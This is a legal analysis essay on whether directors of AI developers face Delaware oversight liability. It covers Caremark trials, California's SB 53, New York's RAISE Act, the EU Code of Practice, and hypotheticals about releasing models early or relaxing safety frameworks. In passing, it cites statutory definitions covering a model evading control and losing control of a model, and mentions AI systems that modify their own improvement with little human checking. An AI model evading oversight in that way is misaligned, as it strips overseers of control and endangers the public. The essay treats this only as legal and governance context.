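*Three Lessons From Three Years* (2023) examined 21 published trial-court opinions on motions to dismiss and concluded that oversight claims remain difficult to plead. They briefly seemed much easier to bring after Marchand, when judges refused to dismiss four of the first nine.

We can't infer much from nine cases about a typical claim's chances, especially since published opinions leave out disputes that settled before a judge ruled. *Oversizing Caremark* (Shiman, 2025) examined every Delaware oversight case since the doctrine began and found that courts rarely impose liability, which supports the pessimistic reading.

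Also, a stockholder who survives a motion to dismiss still has to prove the claim. When ruling on the motion, the judge assumes that the stockholder's specific allegations are true and draws reasonable inferences from them. The rulings in Marchand, Clovis and Boeing therefore established that the directors might have acted in bad faith, without deciding whether they had.

### Two cases that reached trial

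On July 16, 2025, Meta's directors and officers went on trial over stockholders' $8 billion claim that they had failed to make Facebook comply with an earlier agreement with federal regulators to protect users' privacy. In a post listed by the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Shiman describes the case as perhaps the first oversight trial in Delaware's history to involve a director of a public company. The parties settled on the second day, so the court never decided whether the directors had breached their duty.

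Blue Bell's case lasted longer, with a trial that opened in February 2026, more than a decade after the outbreak. Paul Kruse, the former chief executive, testified that the company's leaders regularly reviewed sanitation reports and that the board met monthly and kept detailed minutes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices* (2026). But two days later, the vice president of operations testified that the company had found possible listeria in its products in 2011, and that the chief executive at the time had stopped further testing and sold the products, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026).

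This evidence could be very damaging to an executive without proving much about the other directors, who might not have known. Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Executive Grilled on US Army's Sanitation Concerns* (2026) describes the judge, Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook, pressing witnesses from the company's leadership on what they had known about the risk, when they had known it and what they had done.

The trial ended in late March. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026), published before any ruling, predicted that the directors would very probably win, though the testimony had raised doubts about the company's system for reporting warnings.

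Such trials are rare partly because insurers often pay for settlements, so even a large settlement may cost directors little of their own money. They may worry more about testifying for days about what they ignored. But Blue Bell had much less insurance than most companies in its position, as Bloomberg Law explained in *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026).

### Whose losses count?

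Three people died in the Blue Bell outbreak, but the stockholders sued over the company's losses. Blue Bell had to recall all its products and shut all its plants. It then ran so short of cash that it accepted a private equity investment that diluted existing stockholders, according to CaseBriefsCo's *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Any damages the directors paid would go to Blue Bell, not to the victims' families.

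The duty therefore protects outsiders only indirectly. Directors have a reason to prevent harm to the public because that harm can lead to fines, lawsuits and lost customers, and a stockholder can sue over those costs. If the harm costs the company nothing, the stockholder has no damages to recover.

Suppose someone uses an AI model to cause $200 billion of damage, and the developer pays $20 billion in compensation and fines and loses $5 billion of business. Stockholders could seek at most $25 billion from the directors on the company's behalf. The remaining $180 billion of damage would not count toward their claim. They would be very unlikely to collect the $25 billion, since the record Boeing settlement was about 1% of that amount.

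The gap between the total damage and what the company loses widens as a catastrophe gets worse, because the company loses nothing more once the damage exceeds what it can pay. The frameworks exist largely to prevent harms of this size, so the oversight duty gives directors the least additional incentive to prevent the harms that threaten the public most.

Bankruptcy slightly changes who can sue and who benefits. In the 2025 pharmaceutical case, a court-appointed bankruptcy administrator had the company's successor sue the former directors, so the rule about asking the board first did not apply. Money recovered in such a case would normally help pay creditors, who could include people the company had injured. But those people would share it with banks and suppliers, and the amount would still be limited to what the company could recover.

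The court may dismiss a derivative claim even when the company itself lost money. In December 2025, Will dismissed one against a director who had sexually harassed employees and cost the company about $1.6 million. She reasoned that employment law already provided a remedy, Bubb and Cohen write in a post for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. But Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Ruling Could Encourage Toxic Culture Cleanup* (2026) reports that a month later, the same court let a claim over sexual misconduct proceed against a different company's directors and chief executive. The stockholders in that case alleged failures of oversight.

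### Is the duty too strong or too weak?

Shiman calls the doctrine "oversized" because its reputation exceeds its effect in court. Boards have changed their practices because they believe the law requires more of them, but judges have seldom held directors liable.

Shapira gives the doctrine more credit. In 2023, Delaware courts took a liberal approach to several procedural questions, such as how long stockholders have to sue, and Shapira argues that this made it easier to hold individuals to account. I don't think the two views conflict much. A lawsuit can make minutes and emails public even if the directors eventually win, and a director who has seen this happen elsewhere may well ask about safety more often. But if boards are acting mainly out of an exaggerated fear of liability, they may relax once their lawyers explain the case law.

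Bubb and Cohen think the duty is much too weak. In practice, they argue, a stockholder must show both a violation of law and a risk central to the business to hold directors liable. So a board escapes liability if it fails to notice a disastrous but legal risk (their example is the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank), and usually escapes it if it neglects a serious legal violation in a minor part of the business.

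A particular concern is that directors will treat penalties as a cost of doing business. The argument against doing so depends on a distinction between prices and sanctions. If a government charges a factory for each ton of pollution, the charge is a price, and the factory may reasonably pay it and keep polluting. If the government bans the pollution and fines violators, the fine is a sanction. Governments often choose a ban because they can identify the harmful conduct but cannot measure the harm well enough to price it. A company that breaks the ban whenever the expected fine is smaller than its profit is therefore treating the fine as an estimate of the harm, even though the government never made such an estimate.

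One proposal would replace directors' present oversight duty with two duties. Directors would have to monitor major business risks with reasonable care, although an exculpation clause could protect them from damages. They would also have to monitor compliance with legal prohibitions, whether or not the risk was central to the business. Gross negligence would be enough to breach this second duty, and no exculpation clause would cover that breach.

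The proposal would do more for the public than current law, since directors could no longer neglect a legal prohibition just because it mattered little to profits. But directors could again owe enormous sums for carelessness, the problem that led Delaware to allow exculpation clauses. Will's opinions suggest that at least some judges would resist any large expansion. In the harassment case, she warned against turning the duty of loyalty into "a general morality code."

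An AI developer that disliked a stricter oversight duty could also reincorporate outside Delaware, if its directors and stockholders agreed. Delaware competes for incorporations with states such as Nevada and Texas. Frank Favia, a partner at the law firm Mayer Brown, said in Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* that a ruling favorable to stockholders could weaken Delaware's position.

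## When does departing from a safety framework break the law?

A large AI developer that ignores its published safety framework can now break California law and, from January 1, 2027, New York law. If it changes the framework first, it usually breaks neither law. The difference matters to directors because Delaware courts have mostly confined oversight liability to breaches of law.

### Business risk and legal risk

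Delaware judges treat a board's failure to notice lawbreaking very differently from its failure to notice a business risk. The leading case involved Citigroup, which lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages in the financial crisis. Its stockholders argued that the directors had ignored obvious warnings, including failing mortgage lenders and falling credit ratings. In 2009, Chancellor William Chandler dismissed these oversight claims because the warnings concerned the housing market, not misconduct at the bank. He reasoned that companies have to take risks to make money, and that holding directors liable for underestimating a risk would mean second-guessing business decisions in hindsight. He left open whether neglecting a business risk could amount to bad faith in an extreme case.

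The Delaware Court of Chancery applied this reasoning in the SolarWinds case, which involved a risk much closer to AI safety. In 2020, hackers broke into the software company's update system and used it to reach thousands of its customers, including federal agencies. The board had given committees responsibility for cybersecurity, but stockholders alleged that the full board had not discussed it for more than two years. The court dismissed their suit in 2022, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed.

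Eichenberger, Rotenberg and Sabatier explain in *Artificial Intelligence* that the SolarWinds court regarded cybersecurity as a business risk, so a failure to oversee it could lead to liability only if it violated positive law. Positive law means binding rules such as statutes and regulations, not guidance or good practice. A voluntary safety framework has even less legal force than a regulator's guidance, since the company wrote it and can rewrite it. A board that let executives ignore such a framework would have had much the same defense as SolarWinds' directors.

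The result can be different when the company has broken the law. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* summarizes a case about AmerisourceBergen, a drug distributor that illegally repackaged cancer drugs through a subsidiary. Its directors allegedly ignored years of warnings, including a Justice Department subpoena, before the company incurred $885 million in penalties. In 2020, the Court of Chancery found that the directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability.

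### Directors may not choose to break the law

A separate rule covers directors who knowingly cause the company to break the law. In April 2010, an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine killed 29 miners. Stockholders alleged that Massey's directors had let managers put production ahead of mine safety law, despite a long record of violations.

In 2011, Vice Chancellor Leo Strine had to decide whether to block the sale of Massey Energy. He refused to block it, but he thought the claim against the company's directors would probably survive a motion to dismiss. "Delaware law does not charter law breakers," he wrote. A director who knowingly has the company break the law for profit is disloyal to it, even if the decision makes money.

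Under this rule, a stockholder has to show that the directors knew the conduct was illegal, but not that the board lacked a reporting system or that the risk was mission critical. Directors who honestly relied on a lawyer's advice that a release was legal would have a good defense, especially if the framework used vague terms.

### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers frontier developers, those that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties relevant here apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

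A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

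The framework must cover ten subjects, including:

- how the developer sets capability thresholds and applies safeguards
- how it uses outside assessors
- how it manages risks from models used inside the company
- how it updates the framework
- which governance practices ensure that all this happens

SB 53 requires a developer to "comply with" its own framework, which turns the company's promises into legal duties, but the company still chooses most of those promises. The law doesn't set a capability threshold or require a particular safeguard. For example, a developer has to describe its approach to outside testing, but it could presumably write that it uses outside testers when practical.

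Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. When they make a material change, they must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. No official has to approve the change, and it can take effect before it is published.

Large developers must also disclose how they apply their frameworks. By the time they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their compliance with the framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

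A large developer that fails to comply with its own framework can owe a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. For the smallest company in this group, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The good-faith exception covers only statements, so a company could owe a penalty for a careless breach even if its directors knew nothing about it and so would not be liable to stockholders.

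A penalty this small might not deter a company that could earn far more by releasing a model early. Under Massey, directors who knowingly accept the fine as a cost of doing business are disloyal, no matter how small it is. But a derivative suit recovers only the company's losses, so few lawyers would bring one over a breach that cost the company nothing beyond the fine.

### New York's RAISE Act

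Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's original law in December 2025 and later signed an amendment that brought it much closer to California's. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, describe the amended text as final.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53, the same duty to comply with a published framework, and the same 30-day deadline for publishing material changes. It is stricter in requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject and to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

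A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the act. The office can write rules to implement the act and consider additional reporting requirements, such as having developers send it their frameworks. It could probably require a developer to disclose who approved a change to its framework, but a rule requiring the directors themselves to approve the change would be harder to justify as implementation.

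The act gives private citizens no right to sue over violations. This probably wouldn't stop a derivative suit, because the stockholder would be suing the directors under Delaware law for their part in the company's violation. Both SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave duties under other laws in place.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and mitigate systemic risks from their most capable general-purpose models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Anthropic and OpenAI signed it. Companies that don't sign must still satisfy the act by other means. In August 2026, the Commission is due to gain the power to fine signers and non-signers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

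The Code's chapter on safety and security addresses boards more directly than either American law. Signatories must assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the organization, including the "management body in its supervisory function" (roughly, an American company's board of directors) or another suitable independent body. A signatory can help show that it complies by assigning oversight to a specific board committee, such as a risk or audit committee. The Code also calls for particular executives to manage the risks, someone separate from the main business to monitor that work, and internal or external reviewers to check it.

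The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes the board responsible for oversight but does not require it to approve the framework. A signatory must explain how it will determine that an updated framework is "confirmed," and must give the EU's AI Office access to the new version within five business days of confirmation. The company can choose who confirms the update. OpenAI's governance framework, for instance, provides only for presenting material updates to its Irish board.

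The Code is stricter than SB 53 about content because it calls for frameworks to remain state-of-the-art. A company that removed an important safeguard from its framework could therefore breach the Code even if it followed the right procedure and published its reasons.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes, from January 2027 | Yes, if it has signed |
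| Deadline after a material change | 30 days to publish | 30 days to publish | 5 business days to give the AI Office access |
| Directors' specified role | Receive whistleblower reports | None | Oversight by the board or another independent body |
| Board vote required? | No | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act |

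### How a board vote could become a legal requirement

None of these texts requires directors to vote on a framework or its amendments. The California Legislature gave directors one specific role, which is to receive whistleblower reports. Large developers must give employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents a way to report dangers or violations anonymously. They must share those reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least quarterly, except with any officer or director the report accuses.

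If a quarterly report mentions that an employee believes the company is violating its framework, the report would be good evidence in court that the directors knew of the problem. The report might be mistaken, but directors who never asked about it would have trouble showing good faith.

A company can also create a legal requirement for a board vote by writing one into the safety framework that SB 53 requires. The framework must describe how the developer updates it, and the developer must comply with what it wrote. If the framework requires a board vote on changes and the chief executive changes it without one, the company has probably violated the statute.

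Anthropic requires a board vote in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, so skipping the vote would violate SB 53 only if Anthropic's separate compliance document also required it. OpenAI promises its directors much less, but it does so in the document it has designated as its California framework, so California could seek a penalty if OpenAI failed to present a material update to the Safety and Security Committee.

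### The same release, with and without an amendment

Suppose a large developer's statutory framework requires an outside laboratory to test every new model for biological risk before release. The laboratory needs five weeks, but a competitor is about to launch a similar model.

If the chief executive releases the model on March 1 without the test, the company has failed to comply with its framework, and California can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. If the directors found out afterwards and promptly investigated, a stockholder would have a weak case against them. But if they knew on February 26 that there would be no test, and allowed the release because waiting would cost $40 million in sales, they knowingly let the company break the law, and the lost sales would be no defense.

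Suppose instead that the directors vote on February 26 to require outside testing only "where practicable," after reading a summary of the company's own tests and discussing the risks. The company complies with its framework when it releases the same model on March 1. It has until March 28 to publish the new text and a justification.

Releasing the model also requires the company to publish, by March 1, a summary of how far outside evaluators were involved. A careful reader could learn from it that no laboratory had tested the model, almost four weeks before learning that the company had dropped the requirement.

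If someone later used the model in an attack and the company paid $500 million in settlements, the vote could decide the stockholders' case. Without the amendment, the stockholders could point to a legal violation that the directors knew about, though they would still have to show that it caused the loss, perhaps by proving that the laboratory would have found the danger. With the amendment, they would be challenging an informed business decision, which the business judgment rule would probably protect.

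So the argument that amending first avoids a breach is largely right under the American statutes, but it has limits:

- **Timing:** The amendment has to come before the release. If the directors approve it on March 2, the company has already violated the old text.
- **Procedure:** The company has to follow the framework's own rules for updates. If those rules require consultation with an outside expert, the directors can't skip it.
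- **Honesty:** The old framework might stay on the company's website until March 28. If the company announced on March 1 that the release had followed its published framework, it could violate the ban on misleading statements.
- **Content:** The new text must still cover all the required subjects. A signatory of the EU Code would also have to argue that a framework with optional outside testing was state-of-the-art.

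Directors are safer if they abolish a safeguard than if they ignore it. That may seem perverse, but a law that prevented companies from weakening their frameworks would discourage them from promising much in the first place, and some safeguards do become obsolete. SB 53 only requires the company to explain the change publicly. That could embarrass a company with a poor reason, but the statute doesn't require the reason to be a good one.

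### Promises outside the compliance document

OpenAI and Anthropic both keep some of their safety commitments in voluntary documents, separate from the ones they wrote to comply with the law. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. A company that departs from a voluntary document does not automatically violate its statutory framework.

OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework is also more specific than its governance framework. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards once a model reaches the High or Critical threshold. The governance framework describes similar capability levels but promises only "appropriate" mitigations and an acceptable level of remaining risk, which OpenAI judges from all the available evidence. A prosecutor would find it much easier to prove that a required safeguard was missing than that the remaining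 risk was unacceptable.

Companies have legitimate reasons to separate the documents. Engineers can experiment with a demanding voluntary standard without exposing the company to a penalty whenever they fall short, and a company that faced a penalty for every broken promise would probably make fewer promises. However, the separation also lets a company advertise its strongest commitments in a document it has no direct statutory duty to follow.

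The voluntary documents still have some legal force. SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers everything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, not just what it says about its statutory framework. If OpenAI claimed to be following the Preparedness Framework while knowingly ignoring it, the claim could be illegal. General consumer protection law can also apply to such claims. A company that announced it was abandoning a voluntary commitment would be in a much stronger legal position.

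### Enforcement and federal preemption

No court appears to have imposed a penalty under SB 53, and the RAISE Act is not yet in force. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, accuses the company of violating its internal policies. But the complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53.

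The attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to a Politico report cited in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Under the statute, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, or meets another part of the definition. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents.

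California has since joined Connecticut and Virginia in creating a state-recognized system of independent AI audits, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). An auditor's finding that a company had ignored its framework could give prosecutors and stockholders evidence they would otherwise struggle to obtain.

The federal government may yet preempt, or override, the state laws. President Trump issued an executive order aimed at state AI regulation on December 11, 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, as Alston & Bird notes. In June 2026, two members of Congress, one from each party, released a draft bill that would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

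The dispute was still going on in late November. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a privacy group's opposition to every federal attempt at preemption since the order. Federal law does not appear to have displaced either act so far. If Congress preempted the duty to follow a framework without replacing it, an American developer's framework would become mostly voluntary again, and its directors could rely on SolarWinds more comfortably.

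### Are boards already exposed?

Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* argues that AI safety is plausibly a mission-critical risk, at least at companies whose systems can repeatedly modify the way they improve themselves with little human checking. The argument is stronger for the largest developers because SB 53 requires them to assess and report on the dangers of using their models internally. The post acknowledges that no court has yet applied the mission-critical standard to this kind of AI, and that a failure to report to the state would not by itself prove bad faith.

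Matera's post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog makes the broader but more cautious claim that AI can become mission critical when a company depends on it to obey the law, as when a bank uses machine learning to detect money laundering. Courts would then look for evidence that directors had reviewed how well the system worked. This argument supports liability mainly where a faulty AI system leads to a legal violation, so it is compatible with SolarWinds.

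For most companies, most AI risk is still business risk. If a retailer's chatbot annoys its customers or a developer spends billions on a disappointing model, the directors have at worst made a bad business decision. SB 53 does not require companies below its thresholds to have a framework. Eichenberger and colleagues consider it an open question what the oversight duty requires when AI poses more than a business risk.

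For a large frontier developer, though, the same danger can be both a business risk and a legal one. SB 53 lets the company decide where to set its biological threshold, so whether the threshold is too high is mostly a business question. But if the company's statutory framework required it to test a model against that threshold, whether it did so is a legal question. Directors therefore face more legal risk when executives ignore a strict framework than when they follow a lax one.

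Directors also can't assume that a risk is purely a business risk just because no AI statute covers it. Laws on hacking, consumer deception and public nuisance apply to AI developers too, and the Hugging Face attack led to a lawsuit even though it apparently fell outside SB 53. A stockholder could use a violation of any of these laws in an oversight claim if there was evidence that the directors had acted in bad faith.

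That evidence may come from the company's own lawyers. Stanford's post advises general counsel to brief the board on SB 53 and to present the safety of self-improving AI as a compliance obligation. According to the post, not knowing about the obligation is a governance problem for a board, but doing nothing after hearing about it is a bad-faith problem. The briefing would make directors more likely to prevent a violation and less able to deny knowing about one.

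## Does adopting the framework raise or lower a director's risk of liability?

Adopting a safety framework probably lowers a director's legal risk if the board reads the reports it receives and responds to them, but it raises the risk if the board ignores the framework. The course with the least legal risk for directors may be to weaken the framework before the company departs from it.

The most useful evidence comes from Boeing, whose stockholders sued over aircraft safety both before and after the board built a formal system to oversee it.

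### Boeing with and without a safety committee

The first oversight suit against Boeing's directors survived dismissal in 2021, partly because no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety. After the two 737 MAX crashes, the board created an aerospace safety committee, among other reforms, according to the law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026). In January 2024, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) blew off another Boeing jet at 15,000 feet, and eight people suffered minor injuries. The plug had left the factory without the four bolts meant to secure it, according to Compliance Podcast Network's *Boeing, Caremark, and the Evidence of Good-Faith Oversight*.

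Pension funds that owned Boeing stock sued the directors and officers, alleging that they had failed to act on "dozens" of red flags (Skadden, *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, 2026). The funds also alleged years of violations of manufacturing safety law (Yim, Cohen and Weiden, *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*). The Court of Chancery still dismissed the suit on August 13, 2026. The court noted the new safety committee and a safety organization that the board had created (Skadden, *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors*, 2026).

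Morgan Zurn decided both cases, so a change of judge doesn't explain the different results. But the first suit followed 346 deaths, and the directors had allegedly failed to act after the first crash. A judge would more readily infer bad faith from those facts than from an accident with no deaths, so it is hard to tell how much the committee helped. An AI safety framework could help directors in the same way, but only if it makes executives report to them.

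### Why adoption might lower the risk

A framework that the board has adopted is good evidence that a reporting system exists. The law firm Akin Gump explains in *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026) that the rules for listed companies require things like an audit committee with a charter and independent members, so directors who comply can be fairly confident that nobody will accuse them of having no system. The law provides no such baseline for AI oversight, so a framework is especially useful there because it lets the board create its own.

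Adopting a framework does not always protect directors from liability. Kandi Technologies, an electric vehicle parts maker, had an audit committee, but it allegedly failed to act on years of auditors' warnings about deals with insiders and weak financial reporting. In 2020, the Court of Chancery refused to treat the "trappings of oversight" as a safe harbor, according to Stanford Law School. An AI developer's board would be in a similar position if it adopted a framework and didn't discuss it again until something went wrong.

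Adoption also creates a record of good faith. Stockholders have to prove what directors were thinking, so the defense can benefit greatly from minutes showing that directors asked why a safeguard was late and what would replace it in the meantime. In *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), the law firm Debevoise advises boards to create such records as events occur, assign responsibility for mission-critical risks, and set up ways to escalate and fix problems.

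Directors who vote on a framework can also rely on experts under Section 141(e). If a reputable laboratory tells them a safeguard works, and they believe it in good faith, the law protects them even if the laboratory is wrong. They would lose that protection if they knew the laboratory had tested the wrong model. The section protects only directors, so a chief executive who relied on the same laboratory would need another defense.

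Voting on the framework lets directors invoke the business judgment rule. The rule protects decisions, including a deliberate decision to do nothing, but it doesn't protect directors who never considered the question.

### Why adoption might raise the risk

The most common worry is that plaintiffs can use a framework as a standard to judge directors by. Voluntary standards tend to acquire legal force. Meson gives the example of a federal cybersecurity framework from 2014 that courts later used to define reasonable care, though no law required companies to follow it.

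Failing to follow an adopted framework is a bigger problem for the company than for its directors. If an injured outsider sues the company for negligence, a broken promise to test every model may help prove carelessness. A stockholder suing the directors has to prove bad faith, and a missed standard is weak evidence of that unless the directors knew the company had missed it. It is much stronger evidence if they knew and the law required the company to follow the framework.

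Adoption also makes it hard for directors to deny that they knew the danger was central to the business. This matters little for Anthropic's directors, who could hardly claim to be unaware of catastrophic risk at a company that publishes reports about it. It could matter more at a company like Microsoft, where directors might otherwise argue that a dangerous model was a small part of a large business.

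A third concern is that a framework gives directors more warnings, and they can be liable only for ignoring warnings they received. The second Boeing decision should ease this concern. As Debevoise summarizes it, thorough reporting about serious and recurring risks does not itself establish bad faith. The directors must have consciously ignored a red flag that clearly signaled illegality or impending damage to the company and was closely related to the harm that followed.

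Board minutes can hurt directors as well as help them. Skadden notes that plaintiffs continue to build oversight claims from company records. If the minutes show that directors learned a safeguard didn't work and then moved on to another topic, the directors might have been better off with no minutes. But a board with no records of discussing its main risk is exposed to the kind of claim that Blue Bell's directors faced.

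The arguments that adopting the framework raises liability risk mostly concern directors who learn of a problem and do nothing. Adoption adds little risk for directors who intend to take the framework seriously.

### One early release, four versions

Suppose an AI developer's board consists of the chief executive and eight outside directors. The company's charter includes an exculpation clause. On April 6, tests show that a new model can significantly help a novice make a biological weapon. Adequate safeguards won't be ready until June, but the chief executive releases the model on May 4. In August, someone uses it in an attack, and the company pays $600 million in settlements.

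A stockholder who wants to sue on the company's behalf without first asking the board to sue must show that at least five of the nine directors could not judge that request impartially. The table lists the strongest claim in each scenario. The chances are estimates based on Delaware cases, since no court has considered these facts.

| What happened to the framework | Strongest claim | Against whom | Chance of surviving dismissal |
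|---|---|---|---|
| There was none | The board had no system for monitoring the main risk | All the directors | Fair, if the board had no other system |
| Management adopted it and ignored it | The chief executive knowingly disregarded it | The chief executive | Poor, unless the directors face a serious claim too |
| The board adopted it and ignored it | The directors ignored a warning or knowingly let the company break the law | The directors who knew | Good, if at least five knew and the law required compliance |
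| The board relaxed it before the release | The directors voted in bad faith or for someone else's benefit | The directors who voted for the change | Very poor |

If the board never adopted a framework, an oversight claim against its directors depends on what else the board was doing. If a committee received regular briefings on catastrophic misuse, the directors had an oversight system, and the claim would probably fail. If they never discussed the subject, the case would closely resemble the one against Blue Bell's directors.

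Even then, the directors would have a reasonable defense. Blue Bell had to follow food safety laws, whereas a small developer may have no legal duty to write a framework. Its directors could argue that misuse was a business risk, as in SolarWinds. Stanford's post notes that Delaware courts have not automatically extended the mission-critical standard to software, and that Marchand involved an immediate danger to physical safety. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon seems closer to the contaminated ice cream in Marchand than to the cyberattack in SolarWinds, but a judge could disagree.

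Not having a framework would be legally riskier for a large developer covered by SB 53, because it would itself break the law. If the directors knew about the violation, a stockholder could sue them for knowingly allowing it.

Suppose the chief executive had adopted a framework that prohibited the release, then ignored it and told the directors nothing. The stockholder would have good evidence against the chief executive, who knew the rule and the test results. The stockholder might need to prove only gross negligence, because a Delaware exculpation clause cannot protect officers in a derivative suit.

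A judge would probably dismiss a stockholder's suit against the chief executive, because the claim belongs to the company and eight outside directors who knew nothing about the release could normally decide whether to bring it. They might well fire the chief executive and still decide that a lawsuit would be a distraction.

But their ignorance could also count against them. As in Blue Bell's case, managers' own safety work does not excuse a board that monitors nothing. If the framework never required executives to report to the directors, and the directors never asked for reports, the stockholder could claim that the board had no system for monitoring safety. If that claim looked strong enough, the directors could not impartially decide whether to sue over the same events, so the claim against the chief executive could also go ahead. Leaving the framework to management is therefore a poor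 way for directors to protect themselves.

A framework may require executives to tell the directors when a model crosses a threshold. If the directors had adopted such a framework and the chief executive hid the results, the directors would have a strong defense, because they had set up a reporting system and the chief executive had evaded it.

If all nine directors read the results on April 20, understood that the framework prohibited the release, and did nothing for two weeks, the stockholder would have the best claim of the four versions. It would be strongest if SB 53 required the company to follow this framework. With a voluntary framework, the stockholder would have to argue that the results warned of serious harm to the company. The reasoning in the second Boeing case allows that argument, because the judge, Zurn, looked for notice of either ongoing violations of law or a risk of "serious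 corporate trauma", according to ch-aviation's *Court drops suit against Boeing execs over B737-9 incident*. Still, plaintiffs have rarely won without evidence of illegality.

The number of directors who saw the results also matters. If only a three-member safety committee saw them, the stockholder might be able to show that three directors ignored a warning, but would still be two directors short of the number the suit requires. Boards have good reasons to use committees, but using them means that fewer directors know enough to be liable.

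Suppose the directors did respond on April 20. They questioned the test results, insisted on temporary safeguards, and wrongly concluded that the safeguards satisfied the framework. A judge would probably dismiss the claim, because the law requires only that directors respond in good faith.

Now suppose the board relaxes the framework first. On April 27, the directors hear from the company's safety official and an outside laboratory, discuss the risks for three hours, and vote seven to two to allow release with partial safeguards. The chief executive releases the same model a week later.

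The release now complies with the framework, so the stockholder has to challenge the board's vote to change the framework. The business judgment rule protects that vote, and the exculpation clause protects the directors from damages even if they were careless. The two dissenting votes may also help the majority, since they suggest the directors heard the case against the change.

According to Stanford's post, Helleringer and Möslein argue that directors may one day need to use available AI tools before a court will consider them reasonably informed. That would raise the standard of care, but directors protected by an exculpation clause still wouldn't owe damages for failing to meet it.

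### When relaxing first stops being safe

A conflict of interest could remove the protection of the business judgment rule. Ordinary stock ownership is not a conflict, because it gives directors the same interest as other stockholders. But if five of the nine directors each had a $2 million bonus that depended on the model launching by May 15, the directors would probably have to prove that the decision was fair to the company, and the stockholder could sue without asking the board first.

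Directors can also be conflicted because they are too loyal to someone else. In October 2026, the Court of Chancery blocked a plan to preserve the voting control of two founders of Cloudflare, an internet services company. Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization* reports that stockholders had shown a reasonable chance of proving that a special committee had acted to appease the founders. Cloudflare's founders had an obvious personal stake in the plan, whereas a chief executive who wants to release a model early may simply think it is good for business. But if a founder stood to gain personally from an early release, directors who depended on that founder could have trouble defending their vote.

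Bad faith is harder to prove, because a hurried vote is usually just careless. B. Riley's directors won despite holding one. It would look much worse if the AI developer's directors approved the change without discussing it, knowing that the partial safeguards had failed every test. Backdating the vote would be worse still, because the directors would be hiding that the company had already broken its framework.

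Directors would also lose the protection if they acted for an unlawful purpose. If they removed outside testing from the framework because they expected the laboratory to find something the company would have to report to the state, they would be helping the company hide that information, and following the proper procedure would not protect them. A vote on the framework also would not excuse a release that the directors knew was illegal for some other reason.

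Finally, the vote covers only what the directors knew when they cast it. If the company learns on June 10 that customers are getting around the partial safeguards, the directors have a new warning to deal with. The minutes from April would then show that they understood how serious such a failure could be.

### What a director would actually pay

An exculpation clause helps directors most when they have made a decision, because a judge can dismiss a damages claim over a careless vote without deciding how careless it was. But the clause doesn't cover bad faith or stop a court from blocking a decision.

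Indemnification is a company's promise to cover a director's costs. Under Section 145 of Delaware's corporation law, a company can generally cover those costs only if the director acted in good faith and reasonably believed the conduct was in, or not opposed to, the company's interests.

*AI Comes to the Board Room in a Black Box*, by Irvin, Tucker and colleagues, quotes a typical agreement that treats directors as having acted in good faith if they relied on information from officers, lawyers or carefully chosen experts. A director who adopted a framework after reading such advice would fit this description well. The paper also proposes extending the language to information that officers produce using AI. This could matter a lot at AI developers, which increasingly use models to test and monitor other models. However, the agreement can protect directors only as far as Delaware law allows.

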